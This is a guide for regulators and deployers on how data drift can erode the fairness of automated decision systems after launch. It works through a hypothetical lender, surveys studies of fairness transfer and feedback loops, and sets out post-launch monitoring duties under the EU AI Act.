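# Data drift and fairness duties after launch: a guide for regulators and deployers of automated decision systems

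## How data drift can make a fair system unfair

An automated decision system is software that makes or materially shapes decisions about people, such as whether a bank lends to them, an employer interviews them, or an agency pays them a benefit. Many of these systems use a statistical model fitted to records of past cases. Some legal definitions are narrower. For instance, the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers only employment decisions, and only computational processes derived from machine learning or similar methods.

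Before launch, someone usually tests the system for fairness by comparing its decisions, or its mistakes, across protected groups, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The test uses data from one population at one time. Data drift, or distribution shift, is any change over time that makes the data a system receives differ from the data used to build or test it. Economic change, migration, bugs in data collection and the system's own earlier decisions can all cause it. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, point out that most methods for making a model fair assume that the people it will be used on are just like the people in its training data. That assumption seldom holds for long, and when it fails, a system can become unfair without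 any change to its code.

Four parties are involved. The provider builds the system or puts its name on it. The deployer uses it to make decisions about people. The auditor examines the system against a stated standard and reports the findings. The regulator, a public body, sets or enforces the rules. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

### What moves and what stays fixed

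Let X be the data a lender's system has on an applicant (income, debts, payment history) and Y be the outcome it tries to predict, whether the applicant repays. P(X) describes how common each kind of applicant is, and P(Y) is the share who repay. P(Y|X) is the chance of repayment given a particular file, and P(X|Y) describes how common each kind of file is among repayers or among defaulters. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution P(X,Y), which equals both P(X) × P(Y|X) and P(Y) × P(X|Y). The standard types of drift differ in which of these factors changes.

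In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays fixed. For example, more people on low incomes may apply for loans, but people on any given income repay as often as before.

In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed. For example, loan defaults become more common, but the people who default have similar records to earlier defaulters. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) must then change too. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example in which a patient with the same symptoms is more likely to have the disease during a pandemic. A lender's risk scores become outdated in the same way.

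Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. Under the strict definition, P(X), the distribution of the inputs, stays the same. An example is a rise in interest rates that makes borrowers with the same income and debts more likely to default.

Real cases don't always fit one definition. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, because an old rule that infers creditworthiness from income gradually stops working. But if a given income no longer predicts creditworthiness as it did, P(Y|X) has changed too, and the example is at least partly concept drift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the usual definitions leave some distributions unspecified, such as P(X) under label shift, and that the literature often doesn't discuss them. Barrainkua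 and colleagues judge that most shifts in real settings combine several types. They also list demographic shift, in which the proportions of the groups change. The types are still worth distinguishing because they affect different fairness measures in different ways.

### Three measures of fairness

Let A be an applicant's group and Ŷ the decision, where Ŷ = 1 means approval. Y = 1 means the applicant repays the loan, or would repay it if approved.

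The impact ratio compares rates of favourable decisions:

Impact ratio of group a = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) ÷ the same rate for the most favoured group

New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* uses this definition for hiring software. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. A deployer can compute the ratio on the day of the decisions because it doesn't require outcome data, which is a large part of its appeal. But it ignores who would have repaid, so a model could reach a perfect ratio by approving members of the disadvantaged group at random. The ratio also depends on where the deployer sets the cut-off. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) shows this with two hypothetical groups whose scores are quite different. About 95% of each group got the positive prediction at one cut-off, but the rates were 60% and 90% at a slightly different one.

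The error-rate gap compares mistakes. For wrongful refusals it is:

Error-rate gap = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b) − P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a)

This is the difference between groups in the share of creditworthy people whom the system turns away. A second gap, for people whom the system approves and who then default, has the same form with Ŷ = 1 and Y = 0. When both gaps are zero, the system satisfies equalised odds. The measure takes account of merit, but it relies on recorded outcomes being free of bias, and a lender never sees whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

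Calibration concerns the score behind the decision. If S is the predicted risk of default, the score is calibrated for group a when:

P(Y = 0 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s

Among people given a risk of 20%, about 20% should default, whichever group they belong to.

Ghosh and colleagues cite proofs that a system cannot, in general, have both equal error rates and calibration. Saying that a system "was fair at launch" therefore means little without specifying which fairness measure it met.

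### The four-fifths convention

People who compute an impact ratio tend to compare it with 0.8, a number from US employment practice. Four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the version in the regulations of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies will "generally" treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The same paragraph includes exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference may still be adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not be adverse impact if it is based on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants atypical.

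The 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb and has never been a legal limit. Raghavan and Kim report in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* that US courts, including the Supreme Court in 1988, have declined to treat it as decisive. A ratio under 0.8 does not by itself prove disparate impact, the US term for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, and a ratio over 0.8 does not rule it out. In one of their examples, an employer that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would produce the same ratio with men at the disadvantage. In another, a process that selects 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails with a ratio of 0.75 and a gap of half a percentage point, while one that selects 90% and 73% passes with a gap of 17 points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural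 Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that applying a fixed threshold to a single figure produces false alarms in small groups and misses disparities in large ones.

Its future is doubtful even as a rule of thumb. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional, while noting that they were still in effect. In July, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the agency's interpretive parts of the guidelines, to take effect in January 2027. By October, the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Anyone citing the guidelines should first check that they are still in effect.

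The guidelines cover employment and have never governed lending. Even in hiring, a law can require the ratio to be calculated without setting a pass mark. New York City requires an audit that includes the ratio, but the law does not require any specific action based on the result, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The 0.8 threshold is best used as a prompt to investigate. A ratio of 0.69 or 0.85 does not by itself show whether a lender has broken the law.

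### A lender before and after a downturn

Take an invented lender whose model sorts applicants into a high and a low score band. The model also weighs finer details, so the band does not settle the matter: it approves 80% of applicants in the high band and 30% in the low band. At launch 60% of group A and 50% of group B are in the high band. The approval rates follow:

- Group A: 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 30% = 60%
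- Group B: 0.50 × 80% + 0.50 × 30% = 55%

The impact ratio is 55 ÷ 60, or 0.92. Then a downturn hits the trades in which many members of group B work. Group A's share in the high band slips to 56%, and group B's drops to 20%:

- Group A: 0.56 × 80% + 0.44 × 30% = 58%
- Group B: 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 30% = 40%

The ratio is now 40 ÷ 58, or 0.69. The model has not changed and still approves the same proportion of each band. Each ten-point drop in a group's high-band share lowers its approval rate by five points, and group B's share fell by thirty points while group A's fell by four. With group A's approval rate at 58%, the ratio drops below 0.8 when less than about 33% of group B is in the high band.

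The lender may not notice this from its accuracy figures. Suppose that 90% of applicants in the high band would repay and 40% in the low band, in both groups, before and after the downturn. P(Y|X) then stays fixed and the change is pure covariate shift. Suppose also that in each band the model wrongly refuses 15 applicants in every 100 and wrongly approves 5. Its accuracy is then 80% in each band, so it stays at 80% for both groups after the downturn, however the mix of bands changes. Calibration by band also stays the same, because the repayment rate in each band has not changed for either group.

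Yet group B's creditworthy applicants are worse off. At launch 65 of every 100 applicants in group B would have repaid and the model refused 15 of them, which is 23%. After the downturn 50 would repay and the model still refuses 15, which is 30%. For group A the figure barely moves, from 21% to 22%. The error-rate gap has gone from under two points to about eight, and a deployer that watched only accuracy and calibration would have missed it. (The steady accuracy is itself a piece of luck. *Shift Happens* warns that covariate shift can make a classifier underperform unless it was optimal to begin with, and a model that was weaker in the low band would now be making more mistakes about group B.)

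Label shift leaves a different trace. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analysed the case in which each group's rate of outcomes changes by its own amount while P(X|Y,A), the look of repayers and defaulters within each group, holds still. They proved that error rates then cannot move, because an error rate already conditions on the outcome. Approval rates can, since each is a weighted average:

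Approval rate = π × (share of repayers approved) + (1 − π) × (share of defaulters approved)

where π is the proportion of the group who would repay. The lender's figures show the contrast. In the downturn above, the proportion who would repay fell from 70% to 68% in group A and from 65% to 50% in group B. The last column of the table gives the result if the same falls had come about through label shift.

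| Group A / group B | Launch | Downturn as covariate shift | Same fall in repayment as label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% / 55% | 58% / 40% | 59% / 46% |
| Impact ratio of group B | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 21% / 23% | 22% / 30% | 21% / 23% |
| Repayment in the high band | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 89% / 83% |
| Accuracy | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 81% |

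The impact ratio falls under both covariate shift and label shift. Covariate shift widens the error-rate gap but leaves calibration intact, while label shift breaks calibration without widening the gap. Monitoring accuracy would not reveal the problem in either case, and under label shift accuracy rises slightly for group B.

Asiaee and Aryan conclude that equalised odds is an attractive criterion where a deployer expects groups' outcome rates to diverge. They also show that a model cannot keep approval rates equal through such a change unless it is no better than chance within each group, or the groups' outcome rates happen to move in one exact proportion. The mathematics is sound, but the advice depends on the assumption that the characteristics of repayers and defaulters have not changed. That assumption fails in the covariate version of the downturn, so the protection is lost.

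Concept drift can be even harder to see when it affects only one group. *Unveiling Group-Specific Distributed Concept Drift* (2024) describes this case, in which the link between inputs and outcomes changes for one group but stays constant for the others, and fairness can fall while the model's overall loss (its average error) remains fairly stable. For example, if group B makes up a tenth of applicants and group A the rest, a ten-point drop in accuracy for group B lowers overall accuracy by one point, and a gain of just over one point for group A cancels that out.

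Drift can also do little or no harm to fairness. If group B grows from a tenth of applicants to a fifth and nothing else changes, every measure above keeps its value, because each is calculated within groups. Or suppose both groups lose ten points from the high band, leaving group A at 50% and group B at 40%. Approval rates fall to 55% and 50%, which hurts applicants in both groups, but the impact ratio only slips from 0.92 to 0.91. If group B makes up a tenth of applicants, this change cuts the share of all applicants in the high band from 59% to 49%. The downturn that lowered the ratio to 0.69 cuts that share only to 52%.

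## How well fairness measured at launch carries over

The lender's figures show that drift can make a fairness result invalid or barely change it. In real data, models that were fair in one place have turned out to be unfair in another. Within one place over several years, some gaps between groups have widened, some have narrowed and some have hardly changed.

### Census and hospital data

For years, research on fair machine learning relied heavily on a single dataset, UCI Adult, which comes from a 1994 US census survey and appears in more than 300 papers on fairness. Data from one year can't show how a model performs in later years. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) offered a replacement built from US census surveys, with data for every state and each year from 2014 to 2018. In its main task, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The paper measured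 fairness as the difference between the rates of positive predictions for white and Black people. The impact ratio compares the same rates by dividing one by the other.

When a model trained in one state was tested in the other 49, its accuracy and the gap between groups could each rise or fall. Adjusting the model to close the gap in the state where it was trained did not guarantee that the gap would stay closed elsewhere. Results were much steadier over time. A model trained on national data from 2014 was slightly less accurate by 2018, but its gap stayed essentially constant, as did the gaps of models adjusted for parity at the start.

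That is evidence against assuming that fairness always decays, but it covers four years of economic growth and uses national averages. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) used the same survey data to train models for individual states and compared women with men. It showed that a state's 2014 model could be less accurate in 2018 and also have a wider gap between the two groups. A national average can stay steady even when results change within individual states.

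Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, tested two medical models outside the settings they were trained in. One model, which identified skin conditions, was trained on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service in two US states. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on other cases from that service, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions occurred at different rates, and the images differed, so several types of drift were present at once.

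The other model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained it on data from the general units of a US hospital and tested it in the same hospital's cardiac units. The model under-served patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and over-served them in the cardiac units, even though the accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both. Adjusting its outputs to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units made the model less fair in the cardiac units. The difference in error rates fell almost to zero in the general units but rose from 0.05 to 0.16 in the cardiac units.

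Both tests moved a model from one place to another, so they are most relevant to a deployer that buys a system built elsewhere. They apply less directly to a deployer whose own population is slowly changing.

### Eleven years of surgical records

The best evidence on change over time comes from Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. They studied fairness drift, which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* had defined as "differential performance drift across subpopulations". Their data covered 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained models on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked them every quarter for ten years.

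Each model had two versions. One stayed unchanged, and the other was recalibrated whenever a drift detector found that its calibration had worsened across all patients together. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without rebuilding the model. The mortality model needed two recalibrations, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

| Gap between groups | Frozen model | With updates |
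|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, women and men, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
| Accuracy, women and men, mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy, women and men, pneumonia | Widened | No effect on the gap |
| Accuracy, Black and white patients, pneumonia | Widened | Both groups gained, but the gap remained |
| Calibration, women and men, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stayed steady, and ended wider than in the frozen model |

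In the last row, the frozen model's calibration got worse for men and held steady for women, so the gap between them narrowed. Updating reversed this because it improved predictions more for men than for women. Davis and colleagues think this is probably because 1.58 million cases involved men and 159,000 involved women, so an update tuned to all cases is tuned mostly to men. The result also shows the risk of using the gap between groups as a target, since this one narrowed only because the model got worse for men.

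Calibration gaps between Black and white patients, however, were generally stable, whether or not the models were updated. The study was exploratory and tested many trends at once, though it used a stricter significance threshold than usual. The researchers also built the models themselves, following the design of a widely used surgical risk calculator, and no surgeon acted on the predictions.

Updating a model for accuracy can itself make the model unfair. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues generated 2,000 synthetic loan records in which approval at first depended only on income. They then changed the data so that age counted against applicants. The original model had given age a weight of almost zero (0.01). A new model trained for accuracy gave it −3.45, because it had correctly learned the new pattern. When they tuned a model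 for equal approval rates instead, it lost accuracy.

### A live tax system and a contrary case in credit

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, taxes homes on values that its assessor revises every three years. The values stay fixed between revisions while house prices change. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) compared the assessed values with sale prices. If the county assesses cheap homes at a higher share of their price than expensive ones, the owners of cheap homes pay a higher effective tax rate.

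In the southern suburbs in 2017, assessed values were too high for cheaper homes relative to expensive ones. A home that sold for twice as much as another typically had a ratio of assessed value to price about 27% lower. By the time the county next revised the values, that difference had shrunk to about 23%. (In Liu's terms, the slope of the ratio against price moved from −0.46 to −0.38.) The difference shrank because, between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The assessed values stayed fixed, so they fell fastest relative to prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods, where they had been too high.

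The county also introduced a machine-learning model, one region at a time. In Chicago in 2021, the model removed about half of the bias against cheaper homes. In the southern suburbs in 2023, the same system made no detectable difference. The market had already corrected part of the problem there, and then the boom stalled in the neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest, which left their new values too high. Someone who studied only one of these launches would have credited or blamed the model for changes caused by the market.

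The Chicago estimate is uncertain because it is statistically significant at the 5% level in one specification but not in another. The system also sets values rather than making yes-or-no decisions. But Liu argues that the same thing can happen wherever a model's outputs stay fixed while parts of the market move at different speeds, and gives credit pricing as an example.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) found only small changes in the fairness gaps between racial groups in credit scoring. The data ran from 2015 to 2024 and included a simulated recession in which unemployment rose from about 5% to over 15%. The default rate rose from about 15% to over 23% across the period, yet the gap in positive predictions stayed between about 0.01 and 0.03, and the gap in true positive rates between 0.01 and 0.08. Both gaps changed most during the recession.

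Figures like these from a real lender would be reassuring. But John trained a new model each year on all the earlier years' data, so the study does not show how a frozen model would have fared. The models also flagged very few people as likely defaulters. Their F1 score, which combines the share of defaulters flagged with the share of flags that were correct, was generally below 0.07 out of 1. At these default rates, a score that low means they flagged at most about one applicant in twenty, provided their flags were no less accurate than chance. If the fairness figures use the same cut-off, the gap in positive predictions had little room to grow.

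### Why training a model to stay fair is not enough

Researchers have proposed many ways to train a model so that it stays fair when conditions change. Barrainkua and colleagues warn that correcting for drift and unfairness in two separate steps can give worse results than correcting for them together. But even the joint methods allow one part of the data distribution to change while assuming that another part stays the same.

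| Approach | What may change | What the method relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the training to the new applicants (Coston and colleagues) | The mix of files | A fixed link between files and outcomes, and some data from the new population |
| Use only features that a causal diagram marks as stable (Singh and colleagues) | Whatever the diagram allows | A correct diagram, and no direct change in outcomes |
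| Adjust for new outcome rates (Asiaee and Aryan) | Each group's rate of repayment | Repayers and defaulters in each group who look as they did before |
| Train for stability across group mixes (*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*) | The proportions of the groups | Unchanged patterns within each group |

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) offers a guarantee that covers every mix of groups, so it has the advantage of needing no advance knowledge of the population. But during the lender's downturn, the files within group B changed, and a guarantee about the proportions of A and B does not cover that.

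Schrouff and colleagues considered the feature-selection method for their intensive-care model, but found that drift had affected so much of the data that no usable features remained. The resulting model would have made the same prediction for every patient. They propose testing which parts of the distribution have changed before choosing a remedy. This is sensible, but it requires data from the new population, and before launch a deployer has data only on current applicants. Their test also has limited power in small samples, so finding no change does not prove that nothing has changed.

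Other methods adapt a model using a few labelled cases from the new setting. These avoid some of the guesswork, but a lender must wait months or years to learn who repaid, and meanwhile the model is making decisions about the changed population.

### What a bound on transfer promises

Chen and colleagues take a more cautious route. They leave the model alone and calculate how unfair it could become if the population changed by no more than a stated amount. For label shift between two groups, their bound on the approval gap (the difference in approval rates) is:

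Later gap ≤ launch gap + D(A) × |t(A) − f(A)| + D(B) × |t(B) − f(B)|

Here D is the largest change the deployer allows for in the share of a group who would repay, t is the share of repayers the model approves, and f is the share of defaulters it approves. A model that better separates repayers from defaulters has a larger t − f, so its approval gap can move further.

Suppose the lender had correctly predicted that repayment would fall by 2 points in group A and 15 in group B. At launch its approval gap was 5 points, and t − f was about 0.62 for group A and 0.63 for group B. The bound is then 5 + 1.2 + 9.4, or just under 16 points. If the downturn had been label shift, the gap would have reached 13 points, which is within the bound. But it was covariate shift, and the gap reached 18, so the bound would have misled the lender even though the forecast was correct and the theorem valid.

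The bound for covariate shift instead adds √(β(1 − β) × V) for each group, where β is the group's approval rate at launch. V is the variance, across the launch applicants, of each file's new frequency divided by its old one, and it measures how unevenly the mix of files has changed. If only the split between the lender's two bands changes, this adds 4 points for group A and 30 for group B, giving a bound of 39. The true figure is 18, and a lender deciding whether to launch would learn little from a bound about twice that size.

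The tests on census data show a similar trade-off. For shifts over time, the label-shift bound was higher than the actual change in the gap but of the same order of magnitude. For shifts between states, the covariate-shift bound on approval gaps was useful only for some cut-offs. When both types of shift occur together, a deployer can't combine the two bounds without knowing what the population looked like in between.

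A bound is a figure that the fairness gap will not exceed if the drift is of the assumed type and stays within the assumed limit. It does not predict how far the population will move. Chen and colleagues compare the bound to the margin of error on a measurement and argue that a fairness guarantee should always include one. That seems right, as long as the assumed type and limit of drift are stated beside the figure.

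### When decisions change the later data

A system's own decisions can also change the data it later receives. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked through the simplest case, with one police officer and two districts:

1. Each day the model picks a district at random, with chances in proportion to the crimes on record there.
2. If the officer finds a crime, it goes on the record. The other district adds nothing that day, whatever happens in it.
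3. The longer record makes the model more likely to pick the same district again.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other. Ensign and colleagues proved that the model will eventually send the officer only to the second district. If the two rates are equal, the model never learns that they are, and the long-run split of visits depends on chance, weighted by the records it started with. Both results hold even if officers record crime accurately.

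Reports from residents weaken the loop but don't remove it, because they arrive regardless of where the officer is. If visits were proportional to crime, the first district would get 48% of them. Under the paper's formula, it gets 46% when reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, and 38% when reports have a tenth of the weight of discoveries. The paper also gives a correction to the input data that lets the model learn the true crime rates.

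Lenders, too, learn about repayment only from the applicants they approve. If a lender wrongly stops approving a type of applicant, it stops collecting the evidence it would need to correct the mistake.

Fairness rules can also create feedback loops. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled a single round of decisions and its effect on the people concerned. They found that common fairness criteria do not in general improve a group's position over time, and can harm it where a lender that ignored fairness would not. After the downturn, the example lender approves 58% of group A and 40% of group B. To equalise the rates, it could approve 18 more of every 100 applicants in group B. If it picked them at random from those it had refused in the low band, about 14 of the 18 would default. The defaults would damage their credit records and make group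 B look riskier the following year. The example supports choosing the extra approvals carefully, but it does not show that equal approval rates always backfire. Liu and colleagues also found that measurement error widens the range of conditions in which fairness criteria help.

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. A lender that charges more to applicants it rates as risky makes their loans harder to repay. Some then default because of the price, and the next model is trained on those defaults. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They worked out when repeated retraining produces a stable model, one whose predictions match the outcomes that follow from using it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best available. These results concern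 overall error, and a model can be stable while the gap between groups is wide. If yearly retraining no longer changes a model, the deployer can't take that as a sign that the model is fair.

Some training methods try to allow for these later effects. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, offer an algorithm that keeps the chance of returning a model with an unfair long-term impact below a level the user sets. Such methods estimate the impact from records of what happened after earlier decisions, according to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024). A lender would need such records and would have to assume that borrowers will respond as they did before. The survey also concludes that fairness needs continuous maintenance where the population keeps changing.

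### How much is known about live systems

None of these studies estimates how often live systems become unfair over time. Liu describes the Cook County study as the first to measure fairness drift in the field against actual market prices. In that study, drift made the system fairer before the new model arrived. Liu also cites earlier work by Hodge and colleagues that found the opposite in Detroit, where property assessments became much less fair to owners of cheaper homes because prices fell faster than assessed values.

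Outside property tax, the evidence on live systems mostly concerns overall performance. Davis and colleagues describe a hospital sepsis-detection model that produced 43% more alerts early in the coronavirus pandemic, before staff temporarily switched it off. This is an example of drift in a live system, but the figure isn't broken down by patient group.

The other studies here are further removed from practice. The surgical, skin and intensive-care studies used real patients' records, but the researchers ran the models after the fact. The census studies predict people's incomes, but nobody was using those predictions to make decisions. The policing and delayed-impact results are mathematical, and the two loan studies rely wholly or partly on simulation. Work on auditing also often starts from artificial data. For example, *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a fairness audit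 on 16 diseases using only synthetic patients. Synthetic data is useful because the right answer is known in advance, but it can't show how common a problem is. The evidence that fairness can drift, and how, is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how often it does.

Part of the explanation is that researchers have mostly studied the modelling stage and given little attention to deployment and monitoring, as Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) found in their survey of the field, *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*. Access is another obstacle, and live models can change during a study. In 2020 the US lender Upstart agreed with the civil rights organisation NAACP to let a law firm examine its model. The firm found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants and began looking for a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues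 report that the search took so long that Upstart had updated its model before the firm finished.

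## What EU law requires after launch

Evidence on live systems is scarce. The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force in August 2024, may lead to more of it, because the Act will require providers and deployers to monitor many of these systems after launch. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are either safety-related parts of regulated products or systems intended for a use listed in Annex III. The list includes hiring, education, public benefits and assessing people's creditworthiness, so it covers the example lender's use of its model.

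Most of those duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. For systems tied to regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028.

The table lists the duties in roughly the order drift would trigger them. None of these provisions mentions drift, and only the one on feedback loops mentions bias.

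| Duty | Who acts | Trigger | Is fairness named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data, Article 26(4) | Deployer, if it controls the data | Inputs that are not relevant or representative | Implied by "representative" |
| Monitoring, Article 26(5) | Deployer | None; the duty is continuous | No |
| Suspension, Article 26(5) | Deployer | Reason to think that normal use may create a risk | Implied, through fundamental rights |
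| Updating the impact assessment, Article 27(2) | Public bodies and some private deployers | The deployer considers the assessment out of date | Implied, through fundamental rights |
| Risk management, Article 9 | Provider | None; the duty is continuous | Implied, through fundamental rights |
| Feedback loops, Article 15(4) | Provider of a system that keeps learning | Risk that biased outputs shape later inputs | Yes, as bias |
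| Post-market monitoring, Article 72 | Provider | None; the duty lasts for the system's lifetime | Implied, through the Act's other requirements |
| Corrective action, Article 20 | Provider | Reason to think the system breaches the Act | Implied, through the same requirements |
| Serious-incident report, Article 73 | Provider | A likely link between the system and an incident | Implied, through fundamental rights |

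### What the deployer must notice

The deployer is usually the first to encounter drift because it receives the new applications. The European Commission's online text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to ensure that input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls the data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated copy of the Act, defines input data as the data a system receives to produce an output. For the lender, that means applicants' files, not the records used to train the model.

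Those files were accurate during the downturn and represented exactly the people the lender was judging, so on a narrow reading of Article 26(4) the lender complies. But the Act defines intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies. If the provider specified a population in which half of group B was in the high band, the files no longer match that population. On this wider reading, Article 26(4) would act as a check for covariate shift. Neither reading covers concept drift, which the files alone would not reveal.

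Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the provider largely decides what the deployer monitors. If the instructions mention only accuracy and calibration, the lender could follow them throughout the downturn without noticing that the error-rate gap was widening. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

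If EU financial services law already regulates a deployer's internal governance, as it does for banks, the deployer fulfils the monitoring duty by following those rules. Article 26 does not require the rules to include a comparison between groups. But the exception covers only "the monitoring obligation", so the natural reading is that a bank must still suspend a risky system and report it.

A deployer must suspend its use of a system, and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator), if it has reason to consider that normal use may create a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1). That article covers risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, as well as to health and safety. The Act does not specify how large a gap between groups must be to count as such a risk. An impact ratio of 0.69 would therefore not settle whether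 the lender must suspend use, but the words "reason to consider" and "may" describe a suspicion with some basis, not proof. A lender that saw the ratio fall and then waited two years for repayment data would be taking a legal risk.

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. *Article 27* places this duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. It therefore covers the lender, but generally not a private employer that uses hiring software. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. The downturn would make both parts of the lender's assessment out of date.

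Article 27 requires a deployer to update its assessment if the deployer "considers" that something in it has changed. The article sets no interval for checking, so a deployer that does not look for drift may never conclude that anything has changed. The deployer must send the results of its first assessment to the authority, but the article does not expressly require it to send updates.

### What the provider must do

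Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) treats this as a continuous process. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and later evaluate any new risks that its monitoring data reveal. Recessions are foreseeable, so the provider of a credit model would struggle to justify leaving them out of its analysis.

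Article 15(4) covers feedback loops only in systems that continue to learn after launch. Providers of these systems must eliminate or reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs" influencing later inputs. The policing model that Ensign and colleagues analysed, which updated its records every day, would be an example. A lender's model that stays unchanged for a year until staff retrain it on the applicants it approved has a similar loop, but probably falls outside the rule. Recital 128 describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and yearly retraining by staff is not automatic.

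Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this requirement may cover feedback loops in fixed models, but they point out that the Act does not define "consistent" performance. The example lender's accuracy did not change in the downturn, so by that measure its model performed consistently while it became less fair.

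Post-market monitoring is the broadest of the provider's duties. The European Commission's text of *Article 72* requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies with Section 2 of Chapter III. That section covers matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The monitoring duty also extends to fairness, because Article 10, in the same section, requires providers to look for and correct biases in their data that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

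Article 10, however, concerns the data sets used for training, validation and testing, which do not change in a frozen system. It is therefore debatable whether a data set that was representative at launch can stop complying because the population has changed. The better reading is that it can, because the article's standard for data sets depends on the system's intended purpose, which includes its context of use. The duty to evaluate "continuous compliance" would also have little point for a frozen system if changes around it never counted. No court has decided this, since the requirements do not yet apply.

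A provider also depends on others for its data. A lender knows who repaid and may know which group each borrower belongs to, while the software company that sold it the model may know neither. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers only "where relevant". A provider that wants repayment figures by group should therefore require them in its contract with the deployer.

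Monitoring must also cover interactions with other AI systems, where relevant. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives a hospital example. (CERRE is a think tank, and its members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series that includes this paper.) One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, which improves its accuracy for elderly people. The ward system now receives scores with a different distribution from those used to validate it. This is data drift, and the ward system may perform worse because of it even though nobody has changed that system.

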